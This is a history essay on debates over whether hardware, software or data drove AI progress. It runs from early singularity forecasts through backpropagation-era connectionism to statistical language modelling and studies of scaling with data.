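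The count is rough. It leaves out the cellular machinery that reads the genome, and it measures a program's length, not how hard the program is to find. Still, Kurzweil was right that a short program can produce a very complicated system. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching version of the software behind language models, defines and trains a network like GPT-2 in about 600 lines, not counting general-purpose libraries. The complexity is in the parameters, 1.5 billion of them in the largest GPT-2, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer. But researchers took decades to work out the methods in those 600 lines.

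Allen and Greaves wrote mostly about the brain, but they also considered building intelligence from scratch. There they pointed to the brittleness of existing programs: a chess program could not use its skill at other games, and a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. A language model now handles the tightrope question easily, though its makers built it without a theory of cognition and cannot fully explain how it gets the answer. So scientific understanding was not necessary, as Allen and Greaves had thought, at least for abilities such as these. Their forecast that there would be no Singularity by 2045 cannot be judged yet.

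Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected to a later step of Kurzweil's argument. In a 2006 review of *The Singularity Is Near* for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, he disputed the idea that AI programs would repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpassed people. This extends the software problem beyond the first human-level machine, because programs may face diminishing returns just as engineers do. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He found McDermott's arguments unconvincing, but he thought Kurzweil had described only one plausible future, in which human-level AI comes first from imitating the brain. In Goertzel's alternative, it comes first from programs that are quite unlike people and act in virtual worlds.

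The philosopher David Chalmers was more sympathetic to the forecasters. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. But he judged from the history of the field that the biggest obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore thought hardware trends were a poor guide to the date. He counted machine learning and artificial evolution among the possible routes, and did not claim that people had to understand the mind.

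Chalmers overestimated how far away the algorithms were. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter of a neural network, had been in use since the 1980s and is still used to train the largest networks. Researchers in 2010 could not have known how much of the necessary software they already had.

### Learning in place of writing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to answer the software objection before most of these critics raised it. Moravec had assumed in 1978 that software would keep pace with hardware, but Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gave reasons to think there might be little software to write.

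Bostrom began by rejecting the hand-written approach. Its most ambitious example was Cyc, a giant store of common-sense facts and rules that a team had been typing in for more than a decade. He doubted that such a system would convince any sceptic. He wanted a machine to learn much as a child does, which would require enough computing power, rich sensory data, the right learning rules and a suitable starting structure. Cameras and microphones could supply the data, and perhaps only two or three learning rules would be needed.

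The starting structure worried him most, because evolution might have built a mass of special-purpose circuits into the brain, and engineers would then have to discover each one. He offered several pieces of evidence against this:

- When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region developed sensitivity to visual features.
- People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch.
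- The cortex looks much the same from region to region and even from species to species.
- Human ancestors pulled ahead of other animals in a short time, too short for evolution to have written much detailed content into the new tissue.

Whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than people but no abstract language, which shows that cortex size alone is not enough. Bostrom replied that a simple difference could account for this, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. This is possible, but he had no evidence for it.

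He concluded that neuroscientists might learn the necessary principles in about fifteen years, by 2012, but called this "a wild guess". He estimated that simulating every neuron separately would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, but that Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ would be enough if programs were as efficient as Moravec had assumed. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, though AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ by October 2005 and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, both within the ranges he gave.

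Bostrom's account of the software was half right. Learning did replace most of the work of writing software by hand, but neuroscientists did not supply the method. Bostrom doubted backpropagation on two grounds. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training time rose steeply beyond that. It also needed a correct answer for every output, and he could not see where the answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Those doubts were sensible in 1997, but GPUs later made the training time manageable. For language, the text itself supplies the answers, because a network's guess at the next word can be checked against the word that actually comes next.

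Bostrom also blamed hardware for the earlier failures of AI. He said AI could not possibly have succeeded on machines of 10⁶ operations a second, and nobody has shown that it could have. But he then argued that the cause of past failure was about to disappear, which follows only if hardware was the sole cause. In 2005, when hardware had already exceeded Moravec's figure, he noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field) by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent.

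### Cheap hardware and late ideas

Moravec's experience with his vehicle suggested that slow computers also delay ideas, since a researcher can try only a few of them. Carl Shulman, who studies how AI might develop, argued more generally in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments, train larger networks and notice methods that work well only on large machines. He added that computing power had grown by many factors of ten over the history of AI, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He therefore thought forecasters should focus mostly on hardware, while also accounting for labour and time.

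Vanessa Kosoy, another commentator, objected to the last step because a constant number of researchers does not mean constant algorithms. The same team goes on finding improvements every year. She also asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing would let the 1960s chatbot ELIZA compete with GPT-3, and the answer is plainly no. Mark Xu proposed in reply that every method has a range in which more computing helps, beyond which the returns fall sharply. New methods then matter mainly because they extend that range. On this view both sides have a point, since ELIZA stopped benefiting from more computing almost at once, while neural networks needed a lot of it before they worked well.

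Shulman and Anders Sandberg had earlier pointed out, in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), that if the software critics were right, hardware would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the missing ideas. Suppose a brain's worth of computing costs $2,000 in one year, and its price halves every 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI chips. If the software arrives seventeen years later, the price will have halved ten times, and $2,000 will run about a thousand copies of the program on the day it is finished. Anyone with a large data centre could run millions. The software objection therefore implies a later but more abrupt change, with less time to adjust.

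If software is the bottleneck, a large stock of idle hardware could build up until a single missing program put it to use, which is a good reason not to find the objection reassuring. This has not happened so far. Developers of language models have used computing power about as fast as they could buy it, and each generation of models has done somewhat more than the one before.

### What chess shows

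Chess is a good place to measure the contributions of hardware and software because old programs still run and Elo ratings give a standard scale for playing strength. In the same 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano used chess experiments by Michael Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. He chose a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that he could consider only the computing used during play.

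Christiano asked how much less the 1995 winner would have had to spend on computing power with either modern programs or modern machines. Modern software would have cut the spending by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of far more than 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, software supplied at most a little over a third of the combined gain, even though many more people had worked on it by then.

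He then set the bar at the strength of a 2015 program, and the answer reversed. Software now mattered far more, because no practical amount of computing could make the old program play that well.

Between 1995 and 2015 the price of an operation fell by the same factor whatever the chess program was trying to do, but the saving from better software depends on how strong the program has to be. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and each extra step multiplies the work, so every program's strength rises more and more slowly as it gets more computing, and an old program levels off sooner than a new one. At a modest target the old program needs perhaps 50 times as much computing as the new one. At a high target it may need billions of times as much, or may never get there. Both answers can be right, so a claim that hardware or software "caused most of the progress" depends on the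 target chosen, which often goes unmentioned.

The comparison also makes software look more independent of hardware than it was. Stockfish's developers accept or reject each small change by having the program play thousands of games against itself on volunteers' computers. Nobody in 1995 had the computing power to test so many changes so thoroughly, so part of the gain attributed to better software in the experiment is the result of cheap hardware. Charlie Steiner, another participant, agreed that software adapts to the hardware of its day, but he warned, based on the same data, that software could still change the amount of hardware AGI needs by more than twenty factors of ten, with much less predictable timing.

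### Algorithmic progress in language models

Researchers have since made the same kind of measurement for language models, tracking how much training compute a network needs to predict text at a fixed level of accuracy. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the central estimate, it fell nearly threefold each year. Epoch AI found that, for the GPUs researchers use, the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.4 a year.

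By that comparison, software improved much faster than chips got cheaper. But training compute grew even faster than algorithms improved, mainly because developers spent more money. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to increased compute. Moravec and Kurzweil had extrapolated the price of computing, the slowest of these trends.

The estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on the target. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small networks with and without the main innovations of those years, and could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network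 that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which can process a whole passage in parallel.

The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its scaling law had a larger exponent. Suppose two designs have the same loss at one unit of compute, and their losses then fall as C^(−0.05) and C^(−0.06). The first design needs about ten times as much compute as the second to halve the loss, and about a hundred times as much to cut it to a quarter. These exponents are invented, but Gundlach and colleagues measured the same pattern. They concluded that algorithmic progress had been far slower for small models than people had assumed. Jacob Cannell had made a similar point in the 2021 discussion, writing that the important advances tend to change the shape of the curve.

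Prices have followed a similar trend. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the cost of a given level of language model performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the task. Better chips and competition between sellers also contributed to the decline, so it is a poor measure of software progress alone.

It remains unclear whether software could keep improving if the supply of computing stopped growing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied this with data on four leading AI developers between 2014 and 2024. In one of their models, researchers could make up for scarce computing. In another, which accounted for the computing needed to run experiments at the size of the newest systems, they could not. Neither result deserves much weight, because the data cover only four companies.

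The claim that software does not improve is the objection to the compute forecasters that has held up worst. Allen and Greaves were right that brain scans would not provide the programs, but wrong that engineers would have to understand cognition first. The complaint that people cannot write an intelligent program by hand has held up. Cyc's team wrote rules for decades, but those rules never gave a machine general knowledge comparable to what language models learn from text. Chalmers's objection that somebody has to find the right algorithms has held up in a narrower form, because the algorithms people had to find were methods of learning.

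Faster hardware helped researchers search for better designs. Google's researchers trained their largest transformer for three and a half days on eight GPUs, a run that would have taken centuries on the machines of 1997. A design whose advantage shows mainly at large scale would have looked unremarkable to anyone who could test it only on small networks. But cheap GPUs did not determine that someone would think of the transformer in 2017 rather than in 2012 or 2025, and no one could have predicted that date from chip prices.

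## Connectionists who wanted more compute and data, 1986–2006

Backpropagation, the training method Bostrom doubted in 1998, had been popular for more than a decade by then. Some of the neural network researchers who popularized it later became well-known believers in scale, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* credits a few connectionists with holding the idea long before results supported it. Their writings from 1986 to 2006 support that claim only in part. They knew their networks were tiny and wanted bigger ones, but they mostly treated scale as a difficulty to overcome. Hardly anyone predicted that size alone would bring general intelligence.

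### Backpropagation and the PDP group

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work arguing that thought arises from many simple units working at the same time. Its most influential chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, had circulated a year earlier as a report (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985). It showed how to train "hidden" units, which lie between a network's inputs and its outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues explained that a network without hidden units has no internal representation, so it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

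Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Run the network forwards. Each unit j adds up the outputs yᵢ of the units below it, each multiplied by the weight wⱼᵢ on the connection between them. From this total xⱼ it computes its own output, yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)), a number between 0 and 1.
2. Compare the network's outputs y with the desired outputs d. The error is half the sum of (y − d)².
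3. Work backwards to find δ, the rate at which the error changes with each unit's total input. For an output unit, δ = (y − d) × y(1 − y). For a hidden unit, add up the δ of every unit it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiply the sum by the hidden unit's own y(1 − y).
4. Change each weight wⱼᵢ by −ε × δⱼ × yᵢ, where ε is a small step size.

Backpropagation's backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Without it, a programmer would have to change each weight separately and rerun the network to measure the change in error, which means 10,000 runs for one step in a network with 10,000 weights. Backpropagation made learning practical, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of connections multiplied by the number of examples shown. Harder tasks usually need more of both. Plaut and Hinton wrote that the procedure's "main drawback"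 was the way learning time grows with the size of the task and the network.

The PDP books contain an early argument from scale. Rumelhart and McClelland asked why people are smarter than rats if the cortex works in much the same way in both. They answered that people have much more cortex and also grow up surrounded by other people and the tools of a culture. In later terms, they were appealing to more parameters and better training data. But they were speculating about animals and didn't estimate how large an intelligent machine would have to be or when anyone could build one.

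Some engineers were already thinking about very large networks. In *How to Make a Billion Connections*, Bailey and Hammerstrom (1986) studied how to wire together a million units with a billion connections. They left open what such a machine would be able to do.

### NETtalk and the DARPA study

NETtalk, which learned to read English aloud, was the best-known demonstration of backpropagation in those years. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it a window of seven letters and trained it to name the speech sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. After 50 passes through 1,024 words transcribed from a young child's conversation, it chose the right sound 95 per cent of the time. It scored 78 per cent on the child's next 439 words, which it had not seen.

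The two researchers wrote that limited computing power restricted them to small networks, and that they could train one with a seven-letter window in a few days. Their other figures are consistent with that training time. A network of 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second on a VAX, a common laboratory computer, so one with 18,629 weights would process about one. At five letters a word, 50 training passes would cover about 256,000 letters and take nearly three days.

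NETtalk also provided early evidence about scale. On the thousand most common English words, a network with no hidden units reached about 82 per cent accuracy, and one with 120 hidden units reached about 98 per cent. The error fell as a power law with training, the same form that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models in 2020. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared this curve with the way people acquire skills, but did not use it to forecast what a larger network would do. A commercial speech synthesiser turned the network's output into a voice, which made the remaining errors easier to overlook.

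The clearest statement that neural networks needed better hardware came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), prepared for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. The study's panels worked from October 1987 to February 1988 and heard about 250 presentations. The study measured computers and animals by their number of connections, a measure of storage, and by the connections they process per second, a measure of speed. Processing a connection takes one multiplication and one addition.

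| System | Connections processed per second |
|---|---|
| Personal computer (IBM PC/AT) | 25,000 |
| VAX | 100,000 |
| Typical capability of neural network simulators | about 10⁷ |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 5×10⁷ |
| Fly | 10⁹ |
| Human being | 10¹⁶ |

A human, with 10¹⁴ connections, was beyond the range of the study's chart. The human figure corresponds to about 2×10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, which matches Kurzweil's first estimate and is roughly two thousand times Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children*, published the same year as the study. The panels were more interested in insects and thought researchers would be very pleased to match a fly or a bee. Their hardware forecasts extended only five or six years.

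The study concluded that hardware was holding back important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". But its evidence for this was mixed. Of the 77 applications that researchers described, only four were in practical use, and all four ran on personal computers. The most successful, which stabilised signals on long-distance telephone lines, had a single neuron. The applications the panels plotted needed far less speed and storage than existing simulators offered.

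The study attributed the small scale of this work to a lack of funding. That is plausible, but many of its panellists were neural network researchers who stood to gain from a larger budget. The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. DARPA responded with a two-year programme of "seed grants", as The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported.

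The panels were also too optimistic about hardware. They expected analogue chips, optical devices and other new technology to reach about 10¹² connections a second within five or six years. In 1994 the fastest supercomputer ran at less than 2×10¹¹ FLOP/s, and neither analogue nor optical machines became standard tools.

### Minsky and Papert's objection

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the small demonstrations proved very little. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they had shown that networks that learn only in their final layer could not do some simple-looking tasks, and could do others only with weights that grew enormously with the size of the input. According to the DARPA study, the book's criticism led the agency to abandon neural networks for symbolic AI. Rumelhart and colleagues claimed in the PDP books to have answered the pessimism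 in *Perceptrons* about networks with hidden layers.

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988. According to *reading perceptron book*, a guide to the text, they left the mathematics alone and added a prologue and an epilogue because they felt that people had missed the lesson and that history was repeating itself. The new argument was mainly about scale. Backpropagation, they wrote, is an efficient way of finding which direction reduces the error, but like any method that moves downhill in small steps, it may get stuck or take impossibly long. They argued that an experiment on a small problem cannot reveal this, because the computation required may grow much faster than the problem.

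Minsky and Papert took their example from the PDP books, in which a network learned parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a row of 0s and 1s is odd. With four inputs, the network needed 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 presentations. Minsky and Papert argued that nobody could tell whether this was a good result or a bad one without a theory of why it took so long.

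Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs and found that training time rose roughly as 4ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. A computer that doubles in speed every eighteen months takes three years to gain the factor of four needed for one more input. In a companion paper on 32-input parity, Tesauro found that learning time also grew without limit once the training set reached a critical size, presumably because a fixed number of weights can memorise only so many arbitrary answers.

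Theorists added to the pessimism about neural networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network of three units. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time as the problem grows. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and a method that fails on those can still work well on the problems people care about.

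The best answer available in 1988 was that parity is a very unusual task. Changing any single input always reverses the correct output, so a learner can't generalise from similar inputs. In speech and images, similar inputs usually do belong together, as a slightly shifted "7" is still a 7. NETtalk's 78 per cent on new words was evidence that a network could exploit regularities in a real task. Researchers could also build some of a task's structure into the network. *Modularity and Scaling in Large Phonemic Neural Networks* (Waibel, Sawai and Shikano, 1988) devoted a section to training time and described experiments in assembling a large speech network from smaller ones.

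None of this showed how training time would grow on real tasks. The DARPA study reported that too little was known about this growth. *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks* (1988) was one of the few attempts to relate network size, number of examples and performance on new cases, and it began with a very simple function, whether most of the inputs are on. Minsky and Papert were right that the connectionists could not justify their confidence.

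Later results contradicted Minsky and Papert on the main point. Gradient methods still struggle to learn parity over many inputs, but they handle images, speech and text at scales millions of times larger than in 1988. Minsky and Papert also thought the brain's powers came from many small specialised networks joined in particular ways, and did not expect one large uniform network to reproduce them. Language models are closer to the uniform design than the two expected, although their designers still had to find a good arrangement of the units.

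### Handwritten digits

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, produced the most useful early evidence that backpropagation could work on real data. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) describes a convolutional network they trained on images of digits from US mail. A convolutional network applies copies of the same small feature detectors to different parts of an image. Because the copies share weights, the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable parameters. Sharing weights reduced the data needed much more than the computation, which still depended on the number of connections.

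Their 1998 paper, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a larger version called LeNet-5. By then, a system built on these methods was reading millions of bank cheques a day. The next table compares both networks with NETtalk and the 2006 network of Hinton, Osindero and Teh, which was also trained on digits.

| System | Parameters | Training examples | Training time | Error on new examples |
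|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, 1987 | 18,629 | 1,024 words | a few days | 22 per cent of sounds |
| Zip code network, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 digits | 3 days | 5.0 per cent |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 | 60,000 digits | 2 to 3 days | 0.95 per cent |
| Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006 | 1.7 million | 60,000 digits | about a week | 1.25 per cent |

The error rates are only loosely comparable, since the 1989 digits came from a different and probably harder collection. But training time hardly changed over two decades. Researchers seem to have been willing to wait a few days for a result, and they used faster computers to train bigger networks on more examples.

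"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) comes close to predicting that progress would come from more compute and data. LeCun and his co-authors wrote that learning was replacing hand-made features partly because cheap machines with fast arithmetic let engineers rely on brute-force numerical methods. They also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, found that the error kept falling, and concluded that more data would reduce it further. However, they were writing about reading documents and made no claim about intelligence in general.

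### TD-Gammon

Tesauro had measured how badly backpropagation scaled on parity. In the 1990s, at IBM, he wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated each side's chance of winning from a position. After every move, the program adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. Nobody had to label positions, so more computing produced more training data.

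In his first experiments, published in 1992, the network received only the raw position of the pieces. Playing strength rose with the number of hidden units up to the largest network he tried, which had 40. That one needed about 200,000 games and two weeks on a workstation. Tesauro then added hand-designed features and tested stronger versions against leading human players:

| Version | Hidden units | Games of self-play | Result |
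|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | lost by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | lost by 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | lost by 1 point over 40 games |

The trend across these matches does not isolate the effect of scale, because versions 2.0 and 2.1 also looked further ahead during play than version 1.0, and the opponents varied. Backgammon depends on dice, and one game can be worth several points, so the difference between losing by 7 and losing by 1 in about forty games could easily be luck. Tesauro's 1992 experiment, which varied the number of hidden units and kept the rest of the method the same, is better evidence that size helped.

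Programmers who tried methods similar to TD-Gammon's on chess and Go in the 1990s got much weaker results. Backgammon may have suited the method because the dice force the program to visit a wide variety of positions.

### Deep networks in 2006

By then most machine learning researchers had lost interest in backpropagation. According to Hinton's lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, they thought it could not make good use of several hidden layers, except in special designs such as convolutional networks. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, wrote that neural network research "died again" and reappeared two decades later as deep learning. Many researchers switched to support vector machines, which classify examples using features computed by a fixed method. Hinton (2006) described support vector machines as the current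 version of "denial" about the need to learn features.

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh presented a way to train deeper networks. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below. Once every layer had learned useful features, they adjusted the whole network together. The network misclassified 1.25 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine.

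The three researchers also noted in the paper that their network had about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex has connections, and suggested that much bigger networks might be needed to compete with human shape recognition. Moravec reasoned in a similar way. Hinton repeated the point in *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, a talk summary, where he guessed that computer vision would need about as many parameters as the trillion synapses people use to recognise objects. He was right that networks needed to be bigger but overestimated the number of parameters. The network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million, and by 2015 networks of similar size had roughly matched a trained person on the same test.

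In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), Yoshua Bengio and LeCun used "scaling" in a different sense. They asked, as Minsky and Papert had, how the number of parts and examples a method needs grows as the task gets more complicated. They argued that shallow methods such as support vector machines can need exponentially many, with parity as one example. A network with enough layers can represent parity compactly by combining inputs in pairs and then combining the results. Bengio and LeCun recommended deeper networks and better ways to train them, and did not claim that existing methods would succeed on bigger computers.

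### Hinton's diagnosis after the fact

Hinton's best-known statement on compute comes from the same slides. Under the question of what was actually wrong with backpropagation in 1986, he wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed" and listed four causes:

- The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers initialised the weights "in a stupid way".
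- They used the wrong type of unit.

The slides cite research from 2014, and Rutgers University keeps a copy in a folder dated January 2015. Hinton may have used the list earlier. In a 2012 online course he gave a similar but milder list, saying that computers had been thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. It was milder partly because the course dealt with the failures of the 1990s, when computers were already much faster than in 1986.

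He had explained the failure differently before. In the summary of an undated talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, without mentioning slow computers, and proposed layer-by-layer training as the solution to both problems. His slides, however, describe layer-by-layer training as unnecessary for finding good weights, though helpful when labels are scarce.

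Hinton's numbers hold up well. The VAX in the DARPA study processed 100,000 connections a second. The two gaming GPUs that trained the 2012 contest winner could in principle process more than 10¹², over ten million times as many. That network learned from 1.2 million labelled images, while one of the study's showcase networks, which told rocks from metal cylinders by sonar, had learned from 104 patterns. Training the 2012 network took very roughly 5×10¹⁷ FLOP. At the speed the study gave for a Cray X-MP, that would have taken about 150 years, so better initial weights and better units alone could not have produced the network in 1986.

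The other two causes were real, and fixing them required hardly any extra computing. In step 3 of backpropagation, each layer multiplies the error signal by y(1 − y), which is never more than a quarter. Unless large weights make up for this, five layers can shrink the signal a thousandfold, and the lowest layers hardly learn. A rectified unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so it doesn't shrink the signal. Kunihiko Fukushima had used such units in a vision model in 1969, but deep learning researchers adopted them widely only around 2010, along with rules for choosing initial weights that keep signals at a steady size.

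In 2022 Karpathy tested how much such improvements matter by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network and training it on a similar set of digits. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days for the original. Newer methods, including rectified units, altered copies of the training images and longer training, cut the error by about 60 per cent without a larger network or any newly collected digits. Training on about seven times as many digits reduced the remaining error by roughly a fifth, so better methods helped more than extra data on this small problem.

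Fast hardware could also make up for old methods. In 2010, researchers in Schmidhuber's laboratory set a record on handwritten digits with plain backpropagation on a GPU, without layer-by-layer training or rectified units. These cases suggest that large datasets and fast computers were necessary for the results of 2012, and that better units and initial weights reduced how much data and computing the networks needed. Slow computers probably also delayed the better methods, as Moravec would have predicted.

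Hinton did not claim to have foreseen this. His list describes a mistake that he and his colleagues made, and in his slides he credited the bet on computing to Jeff Dean, a Google engineer who had decided a few years earlier that neural networks might do amazing things with enough computing power. "It is beginning to look as if he was right," Hinton wrote.

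## More data against better algorithms in language processing, 1985–2009

While the best-known neural networks of the 1980s learned from a few thousand examples, engineers at IBM were collecting millions of words of English text. They counted how often words followed one another, a much simpler method than backpropagation. Over the next twenty years, researchers in speech recognition and translation found that such counts became more useful as the text grew, and that adding text often helped more than using a cleverer method. They argued mostly for more data and said less about computing, although computers had to store and search the counts.

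### Counting words at IBM

Robert Mercer joined IBM's new speech recognition group in 1972. Two information theorists, Fred Jelinek and Lalit Bahl, were its intellectual leaders. Many speech recognisers of the time used small artificial grammars, which accept only the sentences that a programmer's rules allow. Jelinek's group treated speech as a noisy channel, as if the speaker's words had passed through a bad telephone line and the computer had to recover them. Given the sounds a, the program looks for the word sequence w that makes

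P(w) × P(a | w)

as large as possible. P(a | w) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. P(w) is the probability that anyone would say those words in the first place, and a program that estimates it is called a language model.

Rules of grammar only accept or reject a sentence, so the group needed another way to get a number for P(w). They counted n-grams, which are sequences of n words in a row. Suppose a collection of text contains "red" 50,000 times, and "wine" comes next in 1,000 of those cases. Then

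P(wine | red) = count("red wine") / count("red") = 1,000 / 50,000 = 0.02.

If "red whine" occurs once, its probability is 0.00002. "Whine" and "wine" sound the same to most speakers, but the program picks "wine" after "red" because it is a thousand times more likely. To score a whole sentence, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words, each given the words just before it.

The method needs a great deal of text. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but a small collection of text will also lack many ordinary ones, which then get a probability of zero. Brown and Mercer (2013) described the group's search for text in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, a talk they gave twenty years after leaving IBM. The group rejected IBM's manuals, Voice of America broadcasts in simplified English and a million words of children's books that typists had copied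 out, because each used too many different words. They then found 1.5 million words of laser patents with a vocabulary of a thousand.

Later they wanted larger vocabularies, which required far more text. They obtained 20 million words of Associated Press news, 60 million from a publisher of Braille books, and about 100 million from depositions that IBM had typed up to defend itself against a government antitrust suit. "There's no data like more data," Mercer said in the talk. People in the field usually date the saying to 1985, but that date comes from later recollection.

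In 1987 or 1988 Brown, Mercer and their colleagues tried the same approach on translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in French and English. Their program, which contained no French grammar, paired sentences by length and estimated from the pairs which French words correspond to which English ones. When they submitted the work to a conference, one reviewer objected that the crude force of computers was not science.

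### A billion words of practice

By the 1990s many language researchers had adopted statistical methods, but they did not keep collecting text as IBM had. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research reported that the average size of the training collections used in papers at one specialist workshop had not grown between 1995 and 2000, although by some estimates the web already held more than 500 billion words. Researchers wanted results they could compare with earlier ones, so they kept using the same standard collections of about a million words. Moravec had described a similar pattern in AI laboratories, whose machines stayed near 1 MIPS while computers got cheaper.

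Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker. They considered designing new algorithms, but first tried giving existing ones much more text, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The program had to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". The experimenters hid each such word in a text, and the program guessed it from the words around it. The task suits large collections because well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything.

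They compared four learning methods:

- Naive Bayes counts how often each nearby word goes with each candidate and combines the counts as if the clues were independent.
- A perceptron is a neural network without hidden units, which adjusts its weights after each mistake.
- Winnow works like a perceptron but multiplies its weights up or down instead of adding to them.
- The memory-based learner looks only at the word before and the word after, and picks the candidate that it has seen most often between those two.

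Banko and Brill trained each method on larger and larger parts of a billion-word collection of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more text than anyone had used for the task. They tested the methods on a million words of *The Wall Street Journal* that were not in the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of words. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words.

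*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper that tested a slightly different set of methods, reported that the worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. This is strong evidence that other researchers had been comparing methods on too little text.

The same curves show that the choice of algorithm still mattered. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, because it used only the two neighbouring words and could learn nothing from words further away, however much text it was trained on. Anyone who picked a method from the small test would have picked badly for the large one, a problem Fairthorne had warned about in the 1960s for experiments on small networks.

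Voting, another common technique, stopped helping as the text grew. A vote among three of the methods on each answer beat the best single method on very small collections, gave little benefit beyond a million words and did slightly worse on the largest collections.

Banko and Brill then asked whether a program could label its own training text. They trained ten versions of naive Bayes on a million correctly labelled words and used them to label other text. They added to the training data only the cases on which all ten agreed.

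| Training text | Accuracy, then/than | Accuracy, among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| plus 10 million words with guessed answers | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| plus 100 million words with guessed answers | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| plus 500 million words with guessed answers | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

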